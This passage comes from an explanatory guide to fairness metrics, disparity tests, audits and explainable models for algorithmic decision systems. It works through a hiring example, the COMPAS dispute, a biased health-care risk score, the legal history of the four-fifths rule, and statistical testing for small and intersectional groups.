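# Disparity tests, audits and explainable models: what tools for examining AI systems can and cannot establish

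## What are disparity tests, audits and explainable models?

Employers, lenders, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets an interview, a loan, extra medical care or a benefit. People can examine these systems with three kinds of tool. A disparity test compares how a system treats different groups, or how well it works for them. An audit examines a system in a structured way against stated questions or criteria and reports the result. The looser term "explainable model" covers both interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow the actual calculation, and post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for an opaque model after training.

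The tools overlap, since most audits of discrimination include disparity tests and an auditor may also use explanation methods. But they examine different parts of a decision, so a good result from one is weak evidence about the parts it did not examine.

Audits were used to study discrimination before they were applied to software. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups and researchers worked together to document racial discrimination, a history that *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces in detail. In the 1970s, the US housing department sponsored large studies that sent testers to look for homes and showed how common discrimination against Black tenants and buyers was. Researchers later turned to correspondence studies, which replace the testers with fictitious applications. In a well-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered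 more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, and the applicants presented as Black got markedly fewer callbacks. Some studies of algorithms borrow this design and have a computer program pose as the user, but people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. Disparity tests have a separate origin in the statistics used in US employment cases. In 2018, developers released early versions of three free toolkits that compute them.

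### One application, from data to decision

A hypothetical company receives more job applications than its recruiters can read, so it buys screening software. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) describes a typical system of this kind. The applicant submits a résumé, answers to a questionnaire or a recorded video. The software breaks this down into data points, and a model recommends whom to advance. An outside firm often builds the model.

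The firm builds the model from training data, in this case the records of past employees. Each record holds some facts about the person and a label, which is the outcome the model is meant to predict. Suppose the label is whether the employee got a good rating from a manager after one year. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the old labels as closely as possible. The model then produces a score for each new applicant, say 64 out of 100. The firm has set a threshold of 70, so it rejects this applicant. Recruiters read the applications that scored 70 or more and choose whom to interview.

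The label deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A manager's rating is a stand-in for good work, and a prejudiced manager gives prejudiced ratings. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide that accompanies one of the toolkits, gives the similar examples of exam results standing in for a teacher's effectiveness and the cost of care standing in for a patient's benefit. A model can predict a bad label very accurately, and a test that checks its predictions against the same label will not expose the problem.

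Sex, race, age and disability are protected attributes, meaning characteristics on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Deleting them from the company's data rarely prevents unequal treatment, because other variables act as proxies. A postcode partly reveals race, and a long break in employment partly reveals sex, since women more often stop work to care for children. Fairlearn's developers prefer the wider term "sensitive feature", which also covers characteristics such as whether someone is a native speaker of a language. They add that keeping such a feature in the model is sometimes better than removing it.

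Now suppose the model is an interpretable one, a simple points system. Everyone starts with 20 points. The model adds 8 for each year of relevant experience, up to five years, and 30 for a professional certificate, and it subtracts 10 for an employment gap of more than a year. Our applicant has three years of experience, the certificate and a gap:

20 + 24 + 30 − 10 = 64

Without the deduction she would have scored 74 and passed, which anyone can check by addition. If the firm had instead used a neural network with hundreds of inputs, a post-hoc method would have to estimate how much each input contributed to her score of 64. That estimate might not be faithful, meaning it might not match what the network computes.

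An explanation covers the step between the applicant's data and her score. It does not show how many other women the system screened out in the same way. That requires a disparity test, which usually looks at who passed and who did not after the system applied the threshold. An audit can examine any stage, including why the firm chose managers' ratings as the label and how the recruiters use the resulting list.

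A test of a system's scores alone would miss what happens at later stages of a decision. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of over 100 field studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. The analysis found substantial further discrimination after the callback, the point at which most of the studies ended. They also cite evidence that judges follow the recommendations of risk-assessment software inconsistently.

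### Counting the outcomes

Before using the software, the company tests it on 200 past employees, 100 men and 100 women, whose records were not used in training. It already knows their ratings, so it can check each prediction. A "positive" prediction means a score of 70 or more, and there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True positive: passed, and had a good rating | 40 | 30 |
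| False positive: passed, but had a poor rating | 20 | 12 |
| False negative: failed, but had a good rating | 10 | 20 |
| True negative: failed, and had a poor rating | 30 | 38 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome, whether or not the prediction was right. It is (40 + 20) / 100 = 60% for men and (30 + 12) / 100 = 42% for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb in employment, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact.

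Error rates use the label as well:

- True positive rate = true positives / (true positives + false negatives). For men this is 40 / 50 = 80%, for women 30 / 50 = 60%.
- False positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives). For men this is 20 / 50 = 40%, for women 12 / 50 = 24%.

Half of each group had a good rating, so both groups have the same base rate, which is the share of people for whom the predicted event occurs. Worse ratings therefore do not explain why the software selects women at a lower rate. It rejects 40% of the women who did the job well, compared with 20% of the men who did. Real groups often have different base rates, in which case some of these measures cannot all be equal across groups at once.

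Once the software is in use, the company can no longer fill in all of this table. It never learns how the people it turned away would have performed, so it can't count false negatives, though it can still compute selection rates. This is one reason Raghavan and Kim want more testing during development, when an examiner has information that a court will lack years later.

### Four questions that people confuse

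A disparity test shows directly whether there is a gap between groups. In the example, selection rates differ by 18 percentage points. The remaining doubt is whether that difference arose by chance, as it can when groups are small.

The ratio of 0.70 doesn't show what causes the disparity. The standard example, retold in Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men were more likely than women to get a place overall, but the pattern mostly disappeared within individual departments. Only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women, and six showed one against men. Women had tended to apply to the departments that were harder to get into. The pool of applicants can also make the ratio misleading. An employer that recruits hard among women may attract more applicants of all levels and see its selection rate for women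 fall, while one that deters most women from applying may see the rate rise.

Several tools help find the cause of a disparity. Breaking the numbers down, as at Berkeley, takes the least work. A paired test submits two applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name, and so isolates the effect of that signal. It would find nothing wrong with the points system above, which ignores names. That system is an interpretable model, and reading its rules gives the best lead because they show the deduction for employment gaps. Someone can then count how many men and women the deduction pushes below 70.

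*Is it unjustified or unlawful?* US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, which is when a practice that is neutral on its face has unequal effects. Subtracting 10 points for being a woman would be disparate treatment, whereas doing so for an employment gap is neutral on its face, and whether it is lawful depends on how well the employer can justify it.

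Raghavan and Kim lay out the three steps of a disparate impact case in employment. The plaintiffs first show, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiffs can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would also meet its needs. Our company would have to show that people with gaps in their employment do worse at the job, and the plaintiffs might reply with a model that drops the deduction and predicts just as well.

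A disparity test is relevant only to the first step. Even at that step, federal courts have declined to treat a ratio of 0.8 as the legal threshold, so a lower ratio does not always establish a case and a higher one does not rule one out. Audits and explanations can provide evidence for the later steps, such as whether an input predicts performance, but a court or regulator must make the judgement.

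The US government has recently been retreating from disparate impact. In July 2026 the Education Department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on job discrimination, approved a final rule rescinding its decades-old guidelines on employee selection and adverse impact, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines of this kind, which the commission and other federal agencies issued in 1978. Disparate impact in employment does not depend on these guidelines, because it has its own section in the Civil Rights Act, which an agency cannot repeal. Private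 plaintiffs and civil rights groups brought most of the cases that shaped it.

*Who must act?* In the example, the outside firm chose the label and built the model, the company set the threshold, and a recruiter picks from the list. Each can plausibly blame another. A similar dispute arose when the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had ignored its advice to use a 99% confidence threshold for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used 80% because that was the default setting. An error rate cannot settle whether the vendor should change the default setting or the police force using the product should. An audit of the whole arrangement can establish who chose what, but it takes a law or a contract to oblige anyone to change it.

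### The main toolkits

Free software does most of the arithmetic above. The main open-source toolkits are AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Aequitas, which all run in the programming language Python.

Fairlearn started at Microsoft. For the 200 past employees, it would return a "demographic parity difference" of 0.18, which is the gap in selection rates, and a "demographic parity ratio" of 0.70, which is the same as the impact ratio. It would also return an "equalized odds difference" of 0.20, the larger of the gaps in true positive rates (0.20) and false positive rates (0.16). Fairlearn can also break ordinary accuracy measures down by group, and it includes methods for reducing a gap. Microsoft (2020) cautioned that no software tool will "solve" fairness in all AI systems.

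Aequitas takes a table with one row per person, containing the label, the model's output and at least one group attribute. According to PyPI's *Aequitas* entry, the tool counts true and false positives and negatives for each group, calculates rates from these counts and compares groups by the ratios of their rates. In the example, the false positive rate is 0.24 for women and 0.40 for men, a ratio of 0.60. A newer module trains models under fairness constraints and compares the results.

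AI Fairness 360, from IBM, has the widest range. It offers measures based on selection rates and error rates, more specialised measures, and algorithms for reducing bias in datasets and models. The "explanations" it advertises explain the fairness measures, not why a model made a decision about a particular person.

Only Fairlearn is clearly under active maintenance. Its version 0.14.0 came out on 7 June 2026, according to piwheels' *fairlearn* listing. The newest release of AI Fairness 360 dates from April 2024, though developers changed its code in November 2025. The newest release of Aequitas dates from January 2024, and developers changed its code in January 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *aif360* page from 2025 lists support only for Python versions 3.8 to 3.11, so anyone starting now will probably have some trouble with installation.

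These toolkits work best for yes/no predictions about people whose data is in a table. Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Bita*, find this limit in most fairness-testing software. The toolkits analyze whatever columns the user supplies. If the company supplies the model's pass or fail results, they measure the gap at the threshold. To measure the gap in actual interviews, the company has to record its recruiters' decisions and supply those instead.

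## Which gaps between groups do the tools measure, and why do the measures conflict?

The hiring software in the example above selects women at a lower rate than men, and it also misses a larger share of the women who do the job well than of the men who do. A vendor could close one of these gaps and leave the other open. Researchers have defined a fairness condition for nearly every gap that the toolkits can compute, and six of these conditions come up often. In the table, A is a person's group, S is the score as a probability, and Ŷ = 1 means that the system made a positive prediction. Y = 1 means that the predicted event occurred, according to the label.

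| Condition | When it holds |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1 given A = a), is the same for every group a |
| Equal opportunity | The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1 and A = a), is the same for every group |
| Equalized odds | The true positive rate and the false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0 and A = a), are both the same for every group |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1 and A = a) is the same for every group |
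| Calibration within groups | P(Y = 1 given S = s and A = a) = s, for every score s and every group |
| Individual fairness | The scores of any two people x and x′ differ by at most L × d(x, x′), where d measures how different the two people are and L is a constant |

Demographic parity protects a group from exclusion, whatever the cause. It does not use the label Y, so prejudiced labels cannot distort it, but it can also allow capable individuals to be passed over. A company could satisfy it by choosing the best 50 men and any 50 women. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel out in the selection rate.

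Equal opportunity requires that people who would succeed if selected be selected at the same rate in each group. The hiring software violates it because its true positive rate is 80% for men and 60% for women. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, because equal opportunity does not limit how often unqualified members of one group are selected.

Predictive parity compares groups by positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people with a positive prediction for whom the event occurs. In the hiring test, PPV is 40/60 = 67% for men and 30/42 = 71% for women. An employer has good reason to want these figures to match, because a pass would then be equally reliable for men and women. But a vendor who quotes only PPV leaves out the 20 good women whom the software rejected.

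Calibration within groups extends the idea to every score. For example, 70% of the people who score 0.7 in each group should turn out to be positive. Some researchers use a weaker version, in which the share of positives at each score only has to match across groups. A lender could satisfy even the strict version by scoring every resident of a poor district at the district's average repayment rate. The scores would be right on average, but the lender would still refuse the reliable borrowers who live there.

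Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork et al., 2012) proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly, which protects a person against arbitrary treatment. The difficulty is in choosing how to measure similarity. In hiring, for example, somebody has to decide whether a two-year break in employment makes two applicants different for the job. If it does, and more women than men have taken such breaks, the condition permits a large gap between men's and women's hiring rates.

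### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Both groups in the hiring example have the same base rate, so it is mathematically possible for the vendor to close every gap at once. Suppose instead that 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and that half of group 1 but a fifth of group 2 would do the job well. Suppose also that the system has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.8 and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 in both groups.

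| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would do well | 500 | 200 |
| Would do well, and selected | 400 | 160 |
| All selected | 500 | 200 |
| Selected in error | 100 | 40 |
| Would do badly | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Among people who would do badly, those in group 1 are four times as likely to be selected as those in group 2. The impact ratio is 0.20/0.50 = 0.4, half the four-fifths threshold.

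The same steps work for any numbers. Let N be the size of a group and p its base rate. Then:

- True positives = TPR × p × N.
- PPV = true positives / (true positives + false positives), so false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
- The false positive rate (FPR) = false positives / [(1 − p) × N].

Putting the first two lines into the third gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

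The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group 1 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group 2. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to prove that predictive parity and equal error rates are incompatible when base rates differ. The usual exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction, though prediction need not be perfect if the system makes no false positives, since both false positive rates are then zero.

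If the company closes a different gap, another one opens. With a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups, equalized odds holds, but PPV is 0.89 for group 1 and 0.67 for group 2, and the impact ratio is 0.53. If the company selects 500 people from each group, at least 300 of those selected from group 2 will do badly, because only 200 people in that group would do well.

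Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, with no threshold involved. They started from calibration within groups and added two conditions. Among people for whom the event occurs, the average score (call it y) should be the same in every group, and so should the average score x among everyone else. When scores are calibrated, the average score of a whole group equals its base rate:

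(1 − p) × x + p × y = p, and therefore x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

With a base rate of 0.5 this becomes x = 1 − y, and with a base rate of 0.2 it becomes x = (1 − y)/4. Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, so the system must give a score of 1 to everyone for whom the event occurs and 0 to everyone else. At least one of the three conditions therefore fails unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

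A system can still be worse than it needs to be on every measure, so these proofs do not show that bias is inevitable or that measuring it is pointless, though they are sometimes cited that way. They also do not help in deciding which condition to give up.

### The COMPAS dispute

The theorems grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, made by a company then called Northpointe. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black and 23.5% of white defendants had scored above 4. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black and 47.7% of white defendants had scored 4 or lower. A positive prediction harms a defendant, so a high false positive rate burdens the group, whereas it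 benefited the job applicants.

Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity, and Flores and colleagues replied that it is calibrated. Chouldechova reanalyzed data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and found that everyone had calculated correctly. The scores were roughly calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 or higher, but the error rates were unequal across the whole range of cutoffs, including 7, which some critics of ProPublica preferred. Some imbalance had to exist because the recidivism rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones.

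The difference in reoffending rates made a gap in false positive rates unavoidable, but it does not fully explain the gap's size, so it is not a sufficient defence of COMPAS. The factor p/(1 − p), where p is the reoffending rate, is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If positive predictive values and true positive rates were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be 1.63 times as high. ProPublica's figures give a ratio of 1.91. Most of the difference between these ratios arises because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones.

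The gap matters once a penalty depends on the score. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which high-risk defendants get a long sentence and low-risk defendants a short one. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups equals the difference in false positive rates times the difference in sentence length. If the sentences were three years and one year, then at ProPublica's rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would receive an extra five months on average.

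Equalising the error rates would have a drawback too. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that a court would have to use different risk thresholds for different races, so it would release some defendants while detaining others who were less likely to reoffend. Reasonable people disagree about whether that is fairer, and further analysis of the Broward data will not settle the question.

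Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found a data error that had gone unnoticed for years. ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders when it built the two-year dataset. Correcting this lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes PPV, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The theorem still applies because it requires only that the base rates differ, though the figures of 51% and 39% are probably too high.

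### Settling for approximately equal

Both proofs concern exact equality, which few people need. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.45, and PPV and TPR at 0.8 in both groups, the false positive rates are 0.20 and 0.16. Many organisations could accept that difference. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) showed that if one tolerates small differences, many models come close to satisfying several supposedly incompatible conditions, and found such models for five real datasets.

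Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had already proved an approximate version of their theorem. They showed that a system can come very close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The two findings are consistent, because whether a system can nearly meet all three depends on how far apart the base rates are and how many percentage points of difference count as small. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, as in the table above, any compromise leaves a substantial gap on at least one condition.

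A good compromise may exist but be hard to find with standard software. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested seven published methods for reducing gaps and a baseline on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attributes, producing 5,440 models. In many cases, the method changed the fairness and accuracy scores by 0.01 or less. Where fairness improved, accuracy often fell, and no method was consistently best. The experiment used simplified yes/no versions of the data, and a specialist who tuned one method to one problem might do better.

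Combining methods doesn't reliably help either. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested combinations on a model that predicts two-year stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Some improved both fairness and predictive performance, which shows that improving one doesn't always mean giving up some of the other. Others had no effect or made things worse. Anyone using these methods has to decide which gap matters most, then test the methods on their own data.

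### Every error rate depends on the label

Four of the six conditions (equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration) use Y, the recorded outcome, which can be wrong. In the hiring test, 38 women failed the screening and had poor ratings, so they count as true negatives. Suppose 10 of them were in fact good employees with a prejudiced manager. The software then missed 30 of the 60 women who were good employees, rather than 20 of 50, and the true positive rate for women is 50%, not 60%.

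COMPAS has the same weakness. ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, then the base rates, the PPV and the calibration curves all reflect that difference.

The best-documented case comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial product that selects patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors decided whether to enrol others above the 55th. The product did not use race as an input.

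The tool was trained to predict the cost of a patient's care. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, including diagnoses and test results, so they could compare the scores with both cost and health. The scores looked fair on cost, since Black patients at the median score had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients were sicker, with 4.8 chronic conditions on average compared with 3.8 for white patients, a difference of 26%.

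The health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors are likely reasons. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore rate Black patients as healthier than they are. To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the threshold were equally sick in both groups. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

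They then trained three new models on the same inputs and changed only the label:

| Label | Black share of the top-scoring 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the original label caused most of the problem and that changing it can fix most of it. The study did not track the use of a corrected product in hospitals, so it does not show whether patients ended up healthier.

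A toolkit given only the scores and the costs would have reported good calibration. The researchers found the problem because they had a second measure of need, which many examiners will not have.

### The four-fifths rule in law and in code

Many users of these measures have borrowed a threshold from US employment law to decide how large a gap is too large. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces disparate impact claims to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Agencies with limited staff needed a quick way to pick out employers for a closer look, and in 1972 California published an 80% test on the advice of a panel of testing specialists. Four federal agencies then included the test in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

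The guidelines told employers that federal agencies would usually treat it as a sign of adverse impact if one group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the highest group's. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact, and a larger one may not, for instance when it is based on small numbers. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance.

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced how this wording became a formula that computer scientists call "disparate impact". The formula comes from a 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues, and getting to it took several changes:

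- What agencies generally regard as evidence became the definition of disparate impact.
- Selection for a job became any favourable outcome, in any field.
- Race, sex and ethnic groups became any characteristic with two values.
- The group with the highest rate became the majority group.

That last change can reverse a result. If a system selects 60% of a minority and 40% of the majority, the formula gives 1.5, which indicates no problem. Under the original rule, the majority's impact ratio is 0.67, which is a sign of adverse impact. Applying the rule outside hiring can also give odd results, because the ratio depends on which outcome is counted. A lender that approves 96% of one group and 90% of another has an impact ratio of 0.94, but it refuses the second group two and a half times as often as the first.

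As of February 2022, six of the seven software products Watkins and colleagues surveyed suggested an 80% threshold. Aequitas applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to measures the rule was not written for, such as false positive rates, and gave a "pass" to systems within it. A tutorial for AI Fairness 360 used an equivalent range on medical spending data. The instructions for Audit-AI, a toolkit from the hiring firm pymetrics, wrongly called 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Only Fairlearn suggested no threshold, and one data scientist who could not find one there took the 80% figure from AI Fairness 360 instead.

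The paper goes a little too far in calling the ratio irrelevant to a legal finding. Regulators used it to decide which employers to pursue, though the paper deliberately sets that use aside. Its main point is right, and 0.8 never had any legal standing in decisions about loans or hospital beds. New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no threshold.

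In hiring, the four-fifths rule is now losing its official standing too. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. In its announcement, the Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 2–1 vote in December covers the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Other agencies could keep applying the guidelines as before, according to the commission's summary of the plan, quoted by the National Law Review.

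## How certain is a measured gap when groups are small or group data are missing?

The hiring software in the running example passed 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The same software would have given different figures for a different set of 200 past employees. Statisticians call this variation sampling error, and it is larger in small groups. An employer with data on everyone who applied last year can calculate that year's gap exactly, but even a process that ignored sex would produce some gap by chance in most years.

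### Comparing a gap with chance

The usual check is the pooled two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap by the typical size of gap that chance alone would produce:

1. Calculate the selection rates p₁ and p₂ of the two groups, which have n₁ and n₂ members.
2. Calculate the pooled rate p, which is everyone selected divided by everyone who applied. If the groups do not really differ, this is the best estimate of the rate they share.
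3. Calculate the standard error, √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].
4. Divide: z = (p₁ − p₂) / standard error.

If the true rates are equal, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time, and by convention a result outside that range is called "statistically significant". US courts have used a similar threshold since *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a jury selection case in which the Supreme Court treated a difference of more than two or three standard deviations as suspect.

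| | Small employer | Large employer | Hiring test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, lower group | 7 of 20 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 42 of 100 |
| Selected, higher group | 50 of 100 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 60 of 100 |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Standard error | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.071 |
| z | 1.2 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap, in percentage points | −8 to 38 | 3.6 to 6.4 | 4 to 32 |

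The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but chance would produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time. The large employer passes the rule, but chance is not a plausible explanation for its gap. The hiring test has the same ratio as the small employer, 0.70, but the evidence for its gap is much stronger.

With a z of 1.2, the small employer could still have a large disparity, because the interval includes a gap of 38 points as well as zero. If the true rates were 35% and 50%, a test on groups of 20 and 100 would reach significance less than a quarter of the time. In very large samples, even a gap that few people would care about can be statistically significant. With half a million applicants in each group, a gap of 0.2 percentage points gives a z of about 2. An examiner should therefore report the size of the gap and its interval alongside the test.

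Error rates are less certain than selection rates because each uses only part of the data. In the hiring test, the true positive rates (80% and 60%) come from 50 good employees of each sex, and the z of 2.2 is solid evidence of a gap. The false positive rates (40% and 24%) come from the 50 men and 50 women with poor ratings, and the z of 1.7 is only weak evidence of a gap.

### Combinations of race, sex and age

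A system can treat men and women alike on average, and Black and white people alike on average, and still treat Black women badly. Examiners therefore also test intersectional groups, which combine several protected attributes.

In *FairLogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) did this for a model that predicts whether a patient newly diagnosed with glaucoma will need surgery within six months. They used the records of 3,880 participants in All of Us, a US research programme. The true positive rate here is the share of patients needing surgery whom the model identified.

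| Group in the test set | Size | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 170 | 0.66 |
| Black men | 130 | 0.72 |
| White women | 238 | 0.78 |
| White men | 247 | 0.45 |

The gap was 0.08 by race and 0.17 by sex, but 0.33 between the best-served and worst-served of the four combined groups. The averages by race and by sex did not show that the model did slightly better for Black men than for Black women, but far worse for white men than for white women. Part of the increase is arithmetic, however. Dividing groups further cannot narrow the gap between the highest and lowest rates, because the rate for a larger group, such as all men, is a weighted average of the rates for Black and white men.

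To estimate what gaps chance alone would produce, the researchers then shuffled the race and sex labels among the patients 200 times and recalculated the gaps each time. The observed gaps were no larger than the typical gaps after shuffling. Souligne and Subbian warn that this does not prove fairness, because their method has little power to detect a problem when race and sex are only weakly related to the outcome.

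That warning matters because the groups are small. If surgery was as common in the test set as in the original cohort (18.7%), the rates for white women and white men are based on about 45 patients each. A plain z-test on those numbers would still give a z of about 3. The shuffling method relied partly on outcomes estimated by a model, which may explain why the two tests disagree. The gap for white men looks worth investigating.

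### False alarms and missed gaps

Testing every combination of traits can also produce false alarms. The Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records, has five categories of race, four of age and two of sex, which makes 40 groups. If a system treated all 40 alike, separate tests at the 5% level would flag two of them on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

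The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This limits false alarms but makes real gaps harder to detect. If 1,000 applicants fall evenly into the 40 groups and half of all applicants pass, a group of 25 needs a gap of about 20 percentage points to reach significance in a single test, and about 33 points after the correction.

A milder correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the share of flagged groups that are false alarms. It sorts the p-values of the m groups from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m × 0.05, and flags the first k groups. For five groups with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so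 the procedure flags three. Using no correction would flag four, and Bonferroni's correction would flag only one.

Neither correction helps if the group is too small. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated the limits in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a system rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections before the gap counts as significant. If it rejects 90%, even a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 people. At that rate, the chance of 35 rejections out of 35 is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the limit for one side of a two-sided test at the 5% level. Many employers reject more than 90% of applicants, so often no test of selection rates can show a significant gap for the smallest groups.

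Their own method uses a large-sample test much like the one above when the group and everyone else each include at least 30 people selected and 30 rejected. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which first assumes that all selection rates are equally plausible, updates this with the observed counts, and draws many possible pairs of rates from the result. If the middle 95% of the differences between the paired rates includes zero, the test reports no violation. For the small employer with 7 of 20, that range runs from about 35 percentage points below the other group to 9 points above it.

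The researchers compared the new method with a fixed threshold of 10 percentage points on the COMPAS and Adult data, retraining the model on 20 random splits of each dataset. For one small group in COMPAS, the gap exceeded the threshold in about half of the splits, depending only on who was in the test set, while the new method gave the same result in every split. For one large group in Adult, the gap stayed below the threshold but was statistically significant. The threshold therefore produced both false alarms and missed disparities, as Ferrara also argues in his later thesis.

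The paper misstates the four-fifths rule as a difference of 0.2 between selection rates. The rule concerns their ratio, and the two tests are equivalent only when the higher rate is 100%. The method also tests every group at the same 5% level, so someone who runs it on 40 groups still needs to correct for multiple testing.

### Certificates of fairness

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for both certifying a system as fair and flagging unfairly treated groups. The method starts by giving each of the n people in the data a weight of 1/n, then looks for the most even set of weights that would make every gap exactly zero. The data are compatible with no gap if the weights need only slight adjustment, but not if they have to become very unequal. The test statistic, −2 times the sum of log(n × weight), has a known distribution in large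 samples, so it yields a p-value without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution.

Simulations with known gaps tested whether the method's 95% confidence regions contain the true values 95% of the time, as they should. The table compares the method and a faster approximation of it with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data at random.

| Setting | Bootstrap | Empirical likelihood | Faster version |
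|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups, 2,000 people | 90.0% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| 10 groups, 2,000 people | 93.3% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
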